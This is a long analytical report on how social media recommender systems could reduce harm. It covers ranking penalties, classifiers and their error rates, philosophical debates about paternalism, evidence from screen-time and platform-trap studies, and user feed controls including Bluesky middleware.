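The gate is poor at identifying misleading posts, however. It demoted them slightly less than other posts, both in a sample of 400 rated by a language model and in 851 with notes from X's volunteer fact-checkers. It also affected many reliable sources, falling below 0.5 for 47% of posts linking to mainstream news and 63% of those linking to unreliable sites.

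The gate did not reduce engagement in the simulation, but the simulation gave each post views in proportion to its score. In a real feed, people mostly see the posts at the top, and the top tenth of posts were the same with and without the gate. On a real platform, the gate might therefore have little effect on either engagement or the harmful pattern.

A gate that requires replies could backfire on angry posts and make the ragebait problem on X worse, because it counts a furious reply as a thoughtful response. Post A, the pleasant post, gets 0.15 points from comments and Post B gets 0.75, so a threshold between those values would hold back Post A.

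### When a recommendation changes the user's risk

Even a harmless recommendation can affect a user's risk of harm. Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, model a platform that never recommends anything harmful. Its users can still reject its suggestions and find harmful material elsewhere. The recommender tries to maximise:

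probability of a click − λ × probability of harm

If users' tastes are fixed, the probability of harm is (1 − probability of a click) × *h*, where *h* is the chance that a user who looks elsewhere chooses something harmful. More clicks then always mean less harm, so the recommender does best by maximising clicks, whatever the value of the penalty λ.

That changes if people develop a taste for what they watch. Suppose users accept a violent thriller 80% of the time, but watching such films raises *h* to 0.20. They accept a comedy 75% of the time, and *h* stays at 0.05. The probability of harm is 4% with the thriller and 1.25% with the comedy. The comedy is the better recommendation if λ is above about 1.8, but a system that assumed fixed tastes would pick the thriller whatever the value of λ.

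Chee and colleagues tested this idea in simulations that started from real film ratings and assumed a rule for how tastes would change. They counted a film as harmful if the film database IMDb rated its violence, nudity or other content as severe. For action films, a recommender that allowed for changing tastes had a 5.5% chance of leading to harm, compared with 7.1% for one that ignored them. It also had a higher click rate, at 81% compared with 78%. The benefit in practice depends on how much recommendations shape tastes, which remains uncertain.

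A proposal from May 2026 makes the penalty depend on the user's mental state. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, designed a method called RankAid for people with suicidal thoughts:

new score = relevance − α × vulnerability × risk + β × vulnerability × therapeutic value

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1, and the new score can't fall below 0. The platform's administrators choose α and β, which set the strength of the penalty and the bonus. If a user's vulnerability is 0, the score doesn't change.

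In an invented example, a bleak film has a relevance of 0.90, a risk of 0.8 and a therapeutic value of 0.2, while a comedy has 0.75, 0.1 and 0.8. With the weights α and β both set to 0.2, the bleak film ranks first for a user who is not vulnerable. For a user at maximum vulnerability, the comedy ranks first, with a score of 0.89 against 0.78.

The researchers tested RankAid only in a simulation, using film ratings and an imaginary crisis. As vulnerability rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful films in the top ten fell from 9.2% to zero. A standard measure of how well the recommendations matched users' own ratings fell by about a third, from 0.220 to 0.150.

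No suicidal person took part, so the simulation can't show whether the changed recommendations would help anyone. A language model rated the films from their titles, genres and plot summaries, and the same ratings determined which films RankAid demoted and which counted as harmful in the results. The simulation also treated each user's vulnerability as known. A real platform would have to infer it, and might miss people in crisis or mistake fans of bleak films for them.

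### What a classifier gets wrong

Many of these methods rely on a classifier, which is software that estimates whether a post is harmful. Suppose 1% of 100,000 posts are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 900 posts correctly and 1,980 wrongly, so only 31% of its flags are correct. The same classifier does much better when harmful posts are common, and much worse when they are rarer:

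| Harmful posts per 100,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Harmful posts missed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1,980 | 100 | 31% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,998 | 10 | 4% |

The company can require more certainty before flagging a post. Suppose a stricter setting catches 60% of the 1,000 harmful posts and wrongly flags 0.2% of the harmless ones. It flags 600 posts correctly and 198 wrongly, so 75% of its flags are correct, but it misses 400 harmful posts, while the looser setting misses 100. The looser setting is better only if missing a harmful post is at least six times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless one, which is a value judgement, like the choice of λ.

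Human reviewers can correct many of the mistakes. If they judged 95% of the 2,880 flagged posts correctly, they would confirm the flags on 855 harmful posts and 99 harmless ones, so about 90% of the remaining flags would be correct. But reviewers are expensive, and a post may have spread widely before they see it.

The wrong flags won't be spread evenly among writers. People who write about recovering from self-harm use many of the same words as people who encourage it. Suppose 200 of the harmless posts are about recovery, and the classifier wrongly flags 80 of them. The error rate for this group is 40%, although the overall rate is still 2%. These writers lose readers, and people trying to recover may lose a source of support. The people harmed by posts the classifier misses may be just as vulnerable. A company would need to measure errors separately for such groups to notice the problem.

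Classifiers also lack context. Whether a message is harassment can depend on the relationship between sender and recipient, which the text alone may not reveal. For example, "See you tomorrow" is frightening if it comes from a stalker rather than a colleague. Cunningham and colleagues point out that diet videos may be fine for many people but not for someone with an eating disorder. If a classifier gives each video a single harm score, that score will be wrong for some viewers.

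### How the methods compare

| Method | Engagement cost | Ease of gaming | Transparency | Does someone have to define harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty or limit | Depends on λ or the limit | Creators can reword posts to fool the classifier | The company can publish λ or the limit, but individual harm scores are hard to explain | Yes |
| Surveys | None in Meta's two tests | Hard if the company chooses respondents at random | The question is clear, but the predicted answers are not | No, but the wording matters |
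| Quality ratings | Often a short-term loss | Creators can imitate what raters reward | Good if the company publishes its guidelines | Yes, or at least low quality |
| User reports | Probably small | Easy for organised groups | Low if trust scores are secret | No, users apply their own standards |
| Engagement gate | None in simulation | Fake replies take more effort than fake likes, but provoking real ones is easy | Good, since the formula is short | No |
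| Model of changing tastes | None in simulation | Untested | Low | Yes |
| RankAid | Untested, but recommendations matched users' ratings less well | Untested | Low if users don't know how the system has classed them | Yes, and vulnerability too |

Methods that avoid defining harm can reduce it only to the extent that it correlates with something else, such as low interest or a lack of replies. This may be why Meta's interest survey did so little to reduce rule violations. A classifier can target harm directly, but somebody has to decide what counts as harmful, and some harmless posts will be penalised. Age rules for friend suggestions partly avoid this problem.

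A company can also combine methods to rely less on any one of them. Li and Gao added a classifier for misleading text to their gate and gave it a small weight. Misleading posts then fell further than others, while the posts that depended most on quick reactions were still demoted 97% as much as before. At full weight, the classifier undid the gate's effect on the posts that depended most on quick reactions, because the posts it flagged tended to depend less on them.

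## Is it paternalistic to withhold what people choose to look at?

Any ranking that counts harm shows some people less of what they would have clicked on. If the company does this for their own good, it may be treating adults like children. Gerald Dworkin, an American philosopher, sets out three conditions for paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One party acts paternalistically towards another if:

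- the act interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy
- the other person hasn't consented to it
- the only reason for it is a belief that it will benefit that person

Dworkin calls the first condition the trickiest, and it is hard to apply to recommenders. Deleting a video stops everyone from watching it on that platform. If a company only stops recommending it, users can still search for it, so whether this restricts their liberty is debatable. But on an app like TipTop, where people rarely search, the effect can be almost the same as deletion.

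The second condition isn't met if the user has asked for the change. The third depends on the company's motive. A company that demotes gory videos because advertisers avoid them isn't being paternalistic, even if viewers are annoyed. The company would be acting paternalistically if it demoted the same videos only to protect the viewers.

Calling a policy paternalistic in this sense doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Motorcycle helmet laws are paternalistic, and many people support them.

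### When is it acceptable to protect people from themselves?

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic answer for adults in *On Liberty* (1859), where he held that society may use power over them against their will only to prevent harm to others. He wrote that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" (reprinted in Pomona College's *Paternalism*, 2012).

Mill's own arguments may not support so strict a rule. In the earlier essay *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill. One is that interference usually does more harm than good, which supports only a presumption against it. The other is that free choice is valuable in itself, which still allows some kinds of paternalism.

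Mill made an exception for ignorance. If a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and we can't warn him because he speaks only Japanese, we may hold him back. A "soft" paternalist would let him go once he understood the danger, even if he meant to die, while a "hard" paternalist would sometimes still stop him. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher quoted in Arneson (1980), *Mill versus Paternalism*, took the soft view. He concluded that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when a brief intervention is needed to find out whether it is.

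Paternalists also differ in whether they override people's goals. A "weak" paternalist corrects only how people pursue their goals, for example by making them wear seat belts if they care more about safety than convenience. A "strong" paternalist also overrides goals that seem mistaken, for example by making people wear helmets even if they would rather feel the wind in their hair.

### Four cases

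When a company stops suggesting children's accounts to an adult, it is protecting the children. The adult may be harmless and may find the rule unfair, but the rule isn't paternalistic towards him. The reverse rule, against suggesting adults' accounts to children, is paternalistic because it limits a child's options for the child's own good, but the person it restricts is actually a child.

Withholding hateful posts about a minority is mostly not paternalistic. Readers may enjoy the posts, but the people they attack haven't agreed to the risk. Dworkin draws a similar contrast between cigarettes and pollution. Banning the manufacture of cigarettes to protect smokers is still paternalistic, because smokers accept the risk, whereas a ban on polluting the air protects people who never accepted it.

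Whether demoting hateful posts is paternalistic also depends on the company's reason. It is moral paternalism if the company demotes them because they make the reader a worse person. A company that wants to protect the minority needs some reason to think that the posts lead to harm. There is some evidence that they do, because people on Facebook and Twitter whose feeds hid toxic posts wrote less toxic posts themselves. But Kalra found no change in political attitudes, so the size of the harm is uncertain. People can also object to the demotion on free speech grounds, which is a different complaint from paternalism.

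An adult who seeks out videos that encourage eating disorders is a much harder case. Most of the harm falls on her. A soft paternalist would ask whether her choice is voluntary, and an eating disorder can distort a person's judgement about food and weight in particular. That might justify a warning or a pause, but if she then voluntarily chose to continue, the soft paternalist would have to respect her choice. A weak paternalist would ask whether she wants to recover. If she does, the videos defeat her own goal. If she values thinness above health, only a strong paternalist would withhold them.

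The company usually knows none of this. It can see what she watched, which looks much the same whether she is ill, recovering or writing an article about the subject.

Withholding some content may be justified because people would agree to that protection in advance. Dworkin argues that because we know we might become depressed, we would all accept brief interventions against suicide. While they are well, many people might accept a similar rule in case they develop an eating disorder.

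The last case is an adult who watches trivial videos for hours. No single video is harmful, so filtering out harmful videos would not help. The possible harm is the lost time, and how much that matters depends on what the viewer would have done instead. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) criticises traditional recommenders for often leaving self-control entirely to users, and proposes one that favours enriching content. But someone who has worked a long shift may want to spend three hours watching trivial videos.

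### Does it matter that no ranking is neutral?

A common defence of exclusion is that every feed has to put something first. People choose the rules and signals that determine what comes first, and *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that there may be dozens or hundreds of signals.

Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, point out that a cafeteria manager influences what students eat wherever the fruit goes, because students tend to take the food at eye level. They recommend "nudges", which predictably change what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing the incentives. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, and so is moving a post down a feed if people can still find it.

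The argument that no ranking is neutral defeats the objection that a company shouldn't interfere with its feed, since somebody designed the existing feed too. But it doesn't justify any particular exclusion. If it were enough to justify demoting videos about extreme dieting, it would also be enough to justify demoting criticism of the government. The company still needs a separate reason, such as harm.

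The argument also overlooks a way in which rankings can be more or less neutral. A chronological feed favours people who post often, so its effects aren't neutral, but nobody has to decide what is good for the reader. Dworkin asks whether students choose more autonomously when a cafeteria manager places the food at random than when she chooses the same arrangement on purpose. If they do, that counts in favour of a chronological feed, but not of engagement ranking, which companies design to influence what people do, much as a cafeteria might put whatever sells best at eye level.

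The argument also doesn't cover deletion, because a company has to put posts in some order but doesn't have to remove any of them.

### The case against exclusion

Excluding content can hurt the people it is meant to help, for example when a classifier mislabels posts about recovering from self-harm as encouraging it.

The company's staff may also judge harm by their own politics. In experiments described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people on the left mostly supported nudges illustrated with liberal causes and opposed the same nudges illustrated with conservative ones, while people on the right did the opposite. A team whose members share political views could easily see demoting the other side's content as a safety measure but demoting their own side's as censorship.

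Another worry is how much power platforms have. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) argues that structuring how billions of people see the world is an extraordinary power, even if nobody intends to steer them, and that a single executive can change a feed for millions. Platforms also have this power when they rank by engagement, so avoiding exclusions wouldn't remove it. But each exclusion gives unelected managers another judgement to make, and users often can't tell when a post is missing.

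Publishing the rules would help with this. Sunstein says choice architecture should be transparent and open to public scrutiny, at least when officials are responsible for it. Openness may not make a nudge less effective. In a study of end-of-life care, a default worked just as well when people knew it had been picked because defaults usually work.

Finally, a company can wrong an adult even when it is right about what is good for her. Mill thought a person's way of living is best "because it is his own mode", and followers of Immanuel Kant object to overriding a rational adult's decisions, however mistaken. This objection is strong for eating-disorder content and trivial videos but weak for children's accounts, where the adult's choice would harm someone else.

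### Who judges what people really want?

Thaler and Sunstein answer that last objection by saying that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". But Sugden (2016) argues in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of this phrase.

On one reading, people's own judgement means what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Nobody has all of these, so anyone who nudges people has to work out what they would choose if they did. Sugden, an economist, says there is no independent way to tell which real choices are errors. He imagines a man who eats a high-fat diet for years and thinks it sensible. Experts may be right that the man is mistaken, but they would be relying on their own judgement rather than his.

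On the other reading, the phrase refers to what people actually endorse, even when they fail to act on it. Thaler once took away a bowl of cashews at his dinner party because his guests were spoiling their appetites, and they thanked him. Their thanks gave him the evidence of endorsement that the host with the potato chips lacked. Sugden accepts that these guests wanted the nudge, but thinks such cases are much rarer than Thaler and Sunstein's argument requires.

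His objection applies to this defence of nudging, but there are other defences. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, agrees that people lack the stable preferences that the first reading requires, but still defends some paternalistic nudges. Justice Everywhere's *What I Really, Really Want* argues that policymakers should nudge people who predictably fail to satisfy their own true preferences.

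Even acting against one's own goal doesn't prove a loss of self-control. In *Taking the New Year's Resolution Test seriously*, Grubiak, Isoni and colleagues (2021) describe a study in which 142 people recalled the previous day's desires. Of every 100 desires that conflicted with a goal, people didn't try to resist 44, and tried but failed to resist about 20. Using social media was among the most common failures. In the researchers' own survey, which didn't use a representative sample, people favoured spontaneity about as often as self-control.

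In *Paternalism and Entrepreneurship* (2018), Sugden sides with the self that acts over the reflective self that plans. On his view, a company that supplies hours of trivial video is giving people what they want. In the two-self model of moreish content, by contrast, only the reflective self's preferences count. Experiments can measure how often the two selves disagree, but we can't use them to decide which self to respect.

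### What people do when they can set limits

Mark Zuckerberg told a Los Angeles jury in February 2026 that Instagram is valuable and that this is why "people will want to use it more", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). The opposing lawyer asked whether doing something more could also be a sign of addiction. Zuckerberg said it could, but that he didn't think it applied here, the Daily Journal reports.

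One way to find out is to let people restrict themselves. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) describes an experiment that recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded their screen time with a phone app. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set daily limits on other apps. Changes to the limits took effect the next day, and most people in this group couldn't immediately override a limit once they reached it.

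In an experiment with a tool for limiting screen time, 78% of participants set limits that actually restricted their use and kept using them into the final weeks, although nobody paid them to do so. Over 12 weeks, access to the tool cut use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People who were happy with everything they watched would be unlikely to pay to restrict themselves.

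A second random group received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. So use seems to be partly a habit, meaning that giving in today makes it harder to resist tomorrow. Using a model that allows for this, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total.

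People differ widely from this average. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song put the figure at under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. A single time limit for everyone would be pointless for some people and too weak for others.

These results are good evidence that many adults use social media more than they plan to. They are much weaker evidence for removing any particular kind of content:

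- The limits applied to whole apps, so they can't show which posts people regretted watching.
- Because changes took effect the next day, the planning self always made the decision. The experiment can't answer Sugden's question about which self should count.
- Participants volunteered, and the surveys guided them through setting limits. Fewer people would probably use the same tool if they had to find it themselves.
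- People can overuse something and still be better off with it. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of the benefit to users run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year for each platform.

The participants also consented. Their choices support offering people limits, which isn't paternalistic. It would be paternalistic to impose the same limits on the 42% who were content.

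### Users who wish the product didn't exist

People may also use a product they dislike because everyone else uses it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much money each student would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and made real offers to some of them so that it paid to answer honestly. They then asked about two situations in which other students would leave as well:

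| Who gives up the platform for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Only this student | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| This student, with other participants at the university also offered money to leave | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participants at the university, including this student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

In the last row, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would rather have everyone leave. A company that looked only at the first row would miss this and conclude that its users valued the product highly. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked the users who wanted everyone to leave why they stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out. Staying for that reason doesn't require any loss of self-control. A student can correctly decide to stay on TikTok because her friends are there and still wish it would disappear.

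The exact percentages are uncertain. When asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, far below the 60% in the money question. For Instagram, the direct figure was 57%. The mass departure would also happen only if two thirds of a university's students signed up, according to *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), an earlier version of the study by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues. Students put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram.

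Some students may simply have disliked seeing their friends scroll. The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps and found no such trap, which makes a general dislike of apps or technology companies an unlikely explanation. But few people mind their friends looking at a map, so the comparison can't fully rule out a dislike of other people's scrolling.

A rule that frees people from a trap like this may not be paternalistic, because they would accept it if everyone else had to follow it too. It would still take something away from the users who are glad that TikTok exists. The study concerns whole platforms, so it doesn't show whether a student who watches a particular video wants to see it.

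A more direct test would let a random group of users decide today whether to exclude a pattern, such as extreme dieting videos, from next week's feed. If most chose to exclude it and kept renewing that choice, their earlier viewing would be a poor guide to what they wanted. Even this test could mislead for someone with an eating disorder, since the illness may affect her plans as much as her impulses.

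### Instagram's cosmetic-surgery filters

Meta's executives had an argument about paternalism over filters that make a person's face look as if they have had cosmetic surgery. Instagram had temporarily banned them, and in 2019 executives began discussing whether to lift the ban. Meta consulted 18 experts, who advised that such filters could harm teenage girls, according to Hinchliffe (2026), in *Are Instagram beauty filters harming teen girls?*

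Zuckerberg vetoed a permanent ban on the filters in April 2020 and dismissed the concerns as "paternalistic", according to a lawsuit reported by the Los Angeles Times (2023). As a compromise, the company decided that Instagram would not make or recommend the filters, but other people could still make most of them, though not ones that added surgical lines.

Zuckerberg defended this decision in his February 2026 testimony. He wanted "quite clear evidence" of harm before restricting how people express themselves, and hadn't found the research compelling, according to *Mark Zuckerberg and his Ray-Ban entourage have their day in court* (Feiner, 2026). He also said the effect on usage wasn't a big factor, because the filters weren't very popular. Another executive, whose daughter had experienced body dysmorphia (distress over imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance), had told him at the time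 that she disagreed, and warned that there would be no hard data proving harm "for many years".

Zuckerberg had a point about adults. If Meta had stopped a grown woman from altering her own selfie purely for her own good, it would have met all three of Dworkin's conditions for paternalism. But the altered faces may also harm other people who see them. The experts were also worried about teenage girls, and a ban for under-18s would have left adults free to use the filters.

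Zuckerberg's demand for clear evidence greatly affected the outcome. If the executive was right that proof would take years, requiring it first meant allowing the filters for years. That is reasonable when the aim is to protect adults' freedom of expression, but much harder to justify for a 13-year-old.

The compromise also weakens the general objection to removing content from recommendations. Zuckerberg described the compromise as a balance that let people express themselves as they wished, according to WYSU's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026). If people are still free to use a filter that Instagram won't recommend, they are also free to watch a diet video that it won't recommend, as long as they can search for it.

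### Minors

Mill didn't apply his harm principle to children. People who want to interfere with an adult of sound mind have to justify it, but when the person is a child, the burden falls on those who object. The eating-disorder case is therefore much easier when the user is a child. A company that withholds eating-disorder videos from a 14-year-old who searches for them is being paternalistic, but few people would think it should stop.

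Allcott and colleagues point out that adolescents may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them, and so may show little interest in limiting themselves. If few teenagers turn on a time limit, that doesn't show the rest are content. Young people may also form habits more easily and be less aware of their own self-control problems. Their experiment can't confirm this, because all its participants were adults, with an average age of 34.

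Paternalism towards children still has to benefit them. Social media can entertain teenagers and connect them with people who share their background or experiences, and Allcott and colleagues think it is unclear whether teenagers are better off with no use than with unregulated use. Removing a harmful pattern is easier to defend than keeping children off the platform, because it leaves most of these benefits in place. Even with children, it is hard to decide whether to limit hours of trivial video, since they need some idle time too.

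A company is also a poor substitute for a parent. A parent can tell whether a particular 16-year-old is ready for more freedom, while a company applies the same rule to millions of them and often has to guess who is 16. When it guesses wrong, it either restricts an adult who is entitled to choose or leaves a child without protection.

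## Can users decide for themselves what is excluded?

A user who asks a platform to stop showing diet videos has consented to losing them, so the platform isn't being paternalistic when it complies. Supporters of user choice would settle most arguments about removal this way, by letting people choose their own exclusions or pick someone else to choose for them.

### The controls on offer

Meta's *User Control* lists about twenty controls, and other platforms have similar ones. The main types differ in what they change and how long they last:

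| Control | What it does | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" button | Records that the user rejected a post | No fixed period |
| Keyword filter | Hides suggested posts with chosen words in the caption or hashtags | Until the user changes it |
| Snooze | Pauses suggested posts (Meta) or chosen topics (X) | 30 days on Meta, 24 hours on X |
| Reset | Clears the history behind the recommendations | The system starts learning again at once |
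| Chronological feed | Shows the newest posts from followed accounts | Usually one session on Facebook and Instagram |
| Written request on Threads | Shows more or less of a topic | Three days |

Keyword filters, resets and chronological feeds all have obvious gaps. A keyword filter misses a dieting video whose caption doesn't mention dieting, and it hides posts about recovering from an eating disorder along with posts that encourage one. A reset changes neither the ranking formula nor the user's tastes. In the YouTube experiment, the automated viewers with clean histories saw the largest rise in harmful homepage recommendations. A chronological feed still shows hostile posts from accounts the user follows, and such posts were common on Twitter.

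The newest controls let users describe what they want. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows users an AI-written summary of the topics behind their recommendations and lets them type in topics to see more or less of. It began with short videos in December 2025 and covered the whole app by June 2026, according to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025). X offers paying subscribers custom timelines on more than 75 topics, according to MacRumors' *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom Timelines for Premium Users* (2026). Facebook added written prompts in October, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026).

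On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can ask for changes to their feed by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo", and other people can repost it to apply the same request to their own feeds. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) gives the example of asking for more posts about podcasts. Because the post is public, someone recovering from an eating disorder would have to tell her followers what she was trying to avoid.

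### How much a request counts

*CTRL-Rec* (2025) describes one way to turn a written request into a ranking. A language model judges whether a person who made that request would approve of various items, and a faster model learns to predict those judgements. The recommender then adds the prediction to its usual score:

new score = ranking score + w × predicted approval

Suppose a user asks for fewer arguments, and the model predicts her approval at 0.9 for the pleasant Post A and 0.1 for the angry Post B. If w, the weight on predicted approval, is 1, B still ranks first, with a score of 1.79 to A's 1.45. A ranks first only if w is above about 1.4. The company chooses w, so it can let her type requests while giving them very little weight.

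In a test with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, participants agreed that these controls were valuable. The group was small and recruited partly through personal connections, and choosing a film is easier than deciding how many arguments to see.

X has built many prototypes with sliders and prompts. Nikita Bier, then its head of product, listed the unsolved problems in June 2026, according to Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026). He wasn't sure whether people could express their preferences through such settings, or whether X could turn those preferences into a feed. He also asked whether X should override a user's choice to avoid news when there is an earthquake or a terrorist attack.

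Some users can't say what they want changed. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) cites solid evidence that giving users control makes them more satisfied, even when recommendations become less accurate. But it points out that controls are "useless if you do not know which knob to turn". A teenager who feels worse after an hour on Instagram may not know which posts caused it.

### Mozilla's test and the missing figures

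The largest independent test of such controls is a 2022 study by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, which collected data from 22,722 volunteers who used YouTube. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, according to Engadget. The "dislike" button prevented 12%, and "not interested" 11%.

YouTube can easily block a channel when a user asks, but a click on "not interested" doesn't show whether the user objects to the topic, the presenter or just that video. Even so, the button is a poor way to exclude anything, since Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* found that it let through 89 of every 100 unwanted recommendations. The study also found that many people proceeded by trial and error, with limited success. YouTube may have improved since then, so these findings are a weak guide to its controls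 today.

People seem to use the simplest controls most. In the interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), 21 participants said they marked posts as "not interested", but only three had chosen topics they liked and two had blocked someone to influence their recommendations. Some complained that platforms responded slowly or not at all.

Instagram and Threads announced their written controls without saying how many people use them. Bier said that X's custom timelines and topic snoozing help "power users", which suggests that only a minority use them. Even the European Commission, which regulates the largest platforms in the EU, lacked good data. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the Commission advertised in August 2025 for outside experts to find out, among other things, how often people change their recommendation settings.

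### Why the default matters more

Suppose a control prevents 43% of unwanted recommendations, as the most effective YouTube button did. If it is off by default and 5% of users turn it on, unwanted recommendations across the service fall by about 2%. If it is on by default and 5% turn it off, they fall by about 41%, even though users have the same option and are just as free to change it.

Five per cent may be generous, since only 0.08% of young Instagram users turned on the optional limits on strangers' comments and messages.

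Many users don't know that a setting for excluding content exists, and others never get round to changing it. The people most at risk may also be the least likely to use it. Someone absorbed in extreme dieting videos, for example, has little reason to look for a way to stop them.

Companies choose defaults with these habits in mind. *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026) reports that TikTok sets a 60-minute daily limit by default for minors but leaves it optional for adults. X, by contrast, began using its AI model, Grok, to rank the "Following" feed for all users of the latest app, and opening the app on "For You" even for people who had last used "Following", according to Social Media Today. Users can still get a chronological feed, but they have to select it.

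Whoever sets the default therefore decides for most people, and letting users change it doesn't relieve the company of that decision. A platform could avoid setting a default by making each new user choose, with no option selected in advance. More people would then make a real choice, although many would probably click whatever got them into the app fastest.

### Choosing someone else to rank

People who don't want to adjust settings could let an organisation they trust rank or filter a platform's posts for them. Independent services that do this are called middleware. For example, a civil rights group and a newspaper could each offer their own feed, and parents could choose a family-friendly one.

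Bluesky, a social network with over 45 million accounts, has offered the first large-scale version since 2023. A custom feed there works in three steps:

1. The feed's creator writes a rule, such as "include posts that mention gardening, except those from these spammers".
2. A server reads Bluesky's public stream of posts and keeps the ones that match.
3. When a user opens the feed, the server sends back an ordered list of posts, and the Bluesky app displays them.

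Creators exclude material with lists of blocked accounts and "labellers", services that tag posts. One creator runs a labeller for AI-generated images. Some feeds are personalised, including *Paper Skygest* (2026), which academics built to show users what the people they follow post about research.

For *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) analysed 88,302 custom feeds on Bluesky and interviewed 24 creators and two developers of feed-building tools. They used a feed's likes as a rough count of its subscribers, because Bluesky doesn't publish who has subscribed. About 44% of the feeds had no likes. The rest had a median of three, and only 121 had more than 1,000. At most about 4% of the 33 million accounts in the data had liked any feed.

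Likes probably understate how much people use feeds. Graze Social, a company that hosts thousands of feeds, counted 24.5 billion posts delivered to Bluesky in a year, or about 67 million a day. Some of those posts would have gone unseen because nobody scrolled far enough down the feed.

The most-liked custom feed is now "For You". Its creator, who goes by Spacecowboy, says it "finds people who liked the same posts as you" and shows what else they have liked recently. In *Serving the For You feed*, Spacecowboy describes running it from a living room. Willison (2026), under the same title, reports that it had around 72,000 users by April 2026 and ran on a single gaming PC.

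When people could choose almost any ranking, the favourite was one that predicts what they will like from what they have liked before. This is some evidence that they want personalised feeds and don't just put up with them. But this ranking is based on likes, so angry replies don't raise a post's position, and users can experiment with its settings on a public website.

Spacecowboy also publishes A/B tests, which large platforms rarely do. In one week-long test, demoting popular posts cut "show less like this" requests by 8% and raised feed loads by 2.4%, according to the newsletter Connected Places. Likes rose by 0.24%, too little to distinguish from chance.

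Making middleware open hasn't fully solved its weaknesses. Most of the creators Zhou and colleagues interviewed relied on a few outside tools, one of which hosted 85% of all custom feeds in 2024. Bluesky has more data on clicks and views than the creators do, although it has begun to share some of it. It also controls how easily new users can find custom feeds, and several creators complained that it handled this badly.

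Nearly all the work is unpaid. The developer of one widely used tool had about 150 donors, whose donations no longer covered server costs. Zhou and colleagues studied how people build and use the feeds, but not whether subscribers see fewer harmful posts than they would elsewhere.

The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026) describes an invitation-only app that lets people build feeds in plain language. That could reduce the need for technical skill, but someone would still have to maintain and pay for the feeds.

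### Harms that a personal filter misses

Nearly all these controls determine what a user sees, and none stops a platform from suggesting that user to someone else. A 13-year-old gymnast can mark every stranger as "not interested" and still appear in a predator's suggestions, and she can't block him until she knows he exists.

Supporters of user choice can reply that users should also have a switch that keeps their accounts out of other people's suggestions. This would work for anyone who used it, but few teenagers look for such settings. The switch would therefore have to be on by default for children, which would make it close to the age rule for friend suggestions.

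Children may also lack the judgement to choose their own exclusions. The usual answer is to let parents choose. Instagram, for example, requires a parent's permission before users under 16 can loosen their settings. This protects some children well, but it does least for those whose parents are absent or don't understand the app. It can also reveal a teenager's interests to her family when she has good reason to keep them private.

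Companies also have an incentive to make a control hard to find or tiresome to use if it reduces engagement. An Amsterdam court found in October 2025 that Facebook and Instagram returned users to the personalised feed at the start of each session, and even when they moved between sections of the app. It said that making people choose repeatedly led to "choice fatigue". In a complaint against YouTube, the campaign group EDRi (2026) called the platform's option for a feed without profiling counter-intuitive and difficult to access. DSA Observatory's *Investigation* found limited access to such feeds on Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat.

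Supporters see this as a reason to demand better controls, and the Dutch case suggests they can get them. Meta told the court that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It made them about three months after the ruling, although around 4% of users still didn't have them in mid-March, Fabbri reports. Dutch users can now switch permanently to a feed without profiling, according to *Meta implements and appeals court orders* by Bits of Freedom, the group that sued. Fabbri ends by asking whether people will use the control at all.

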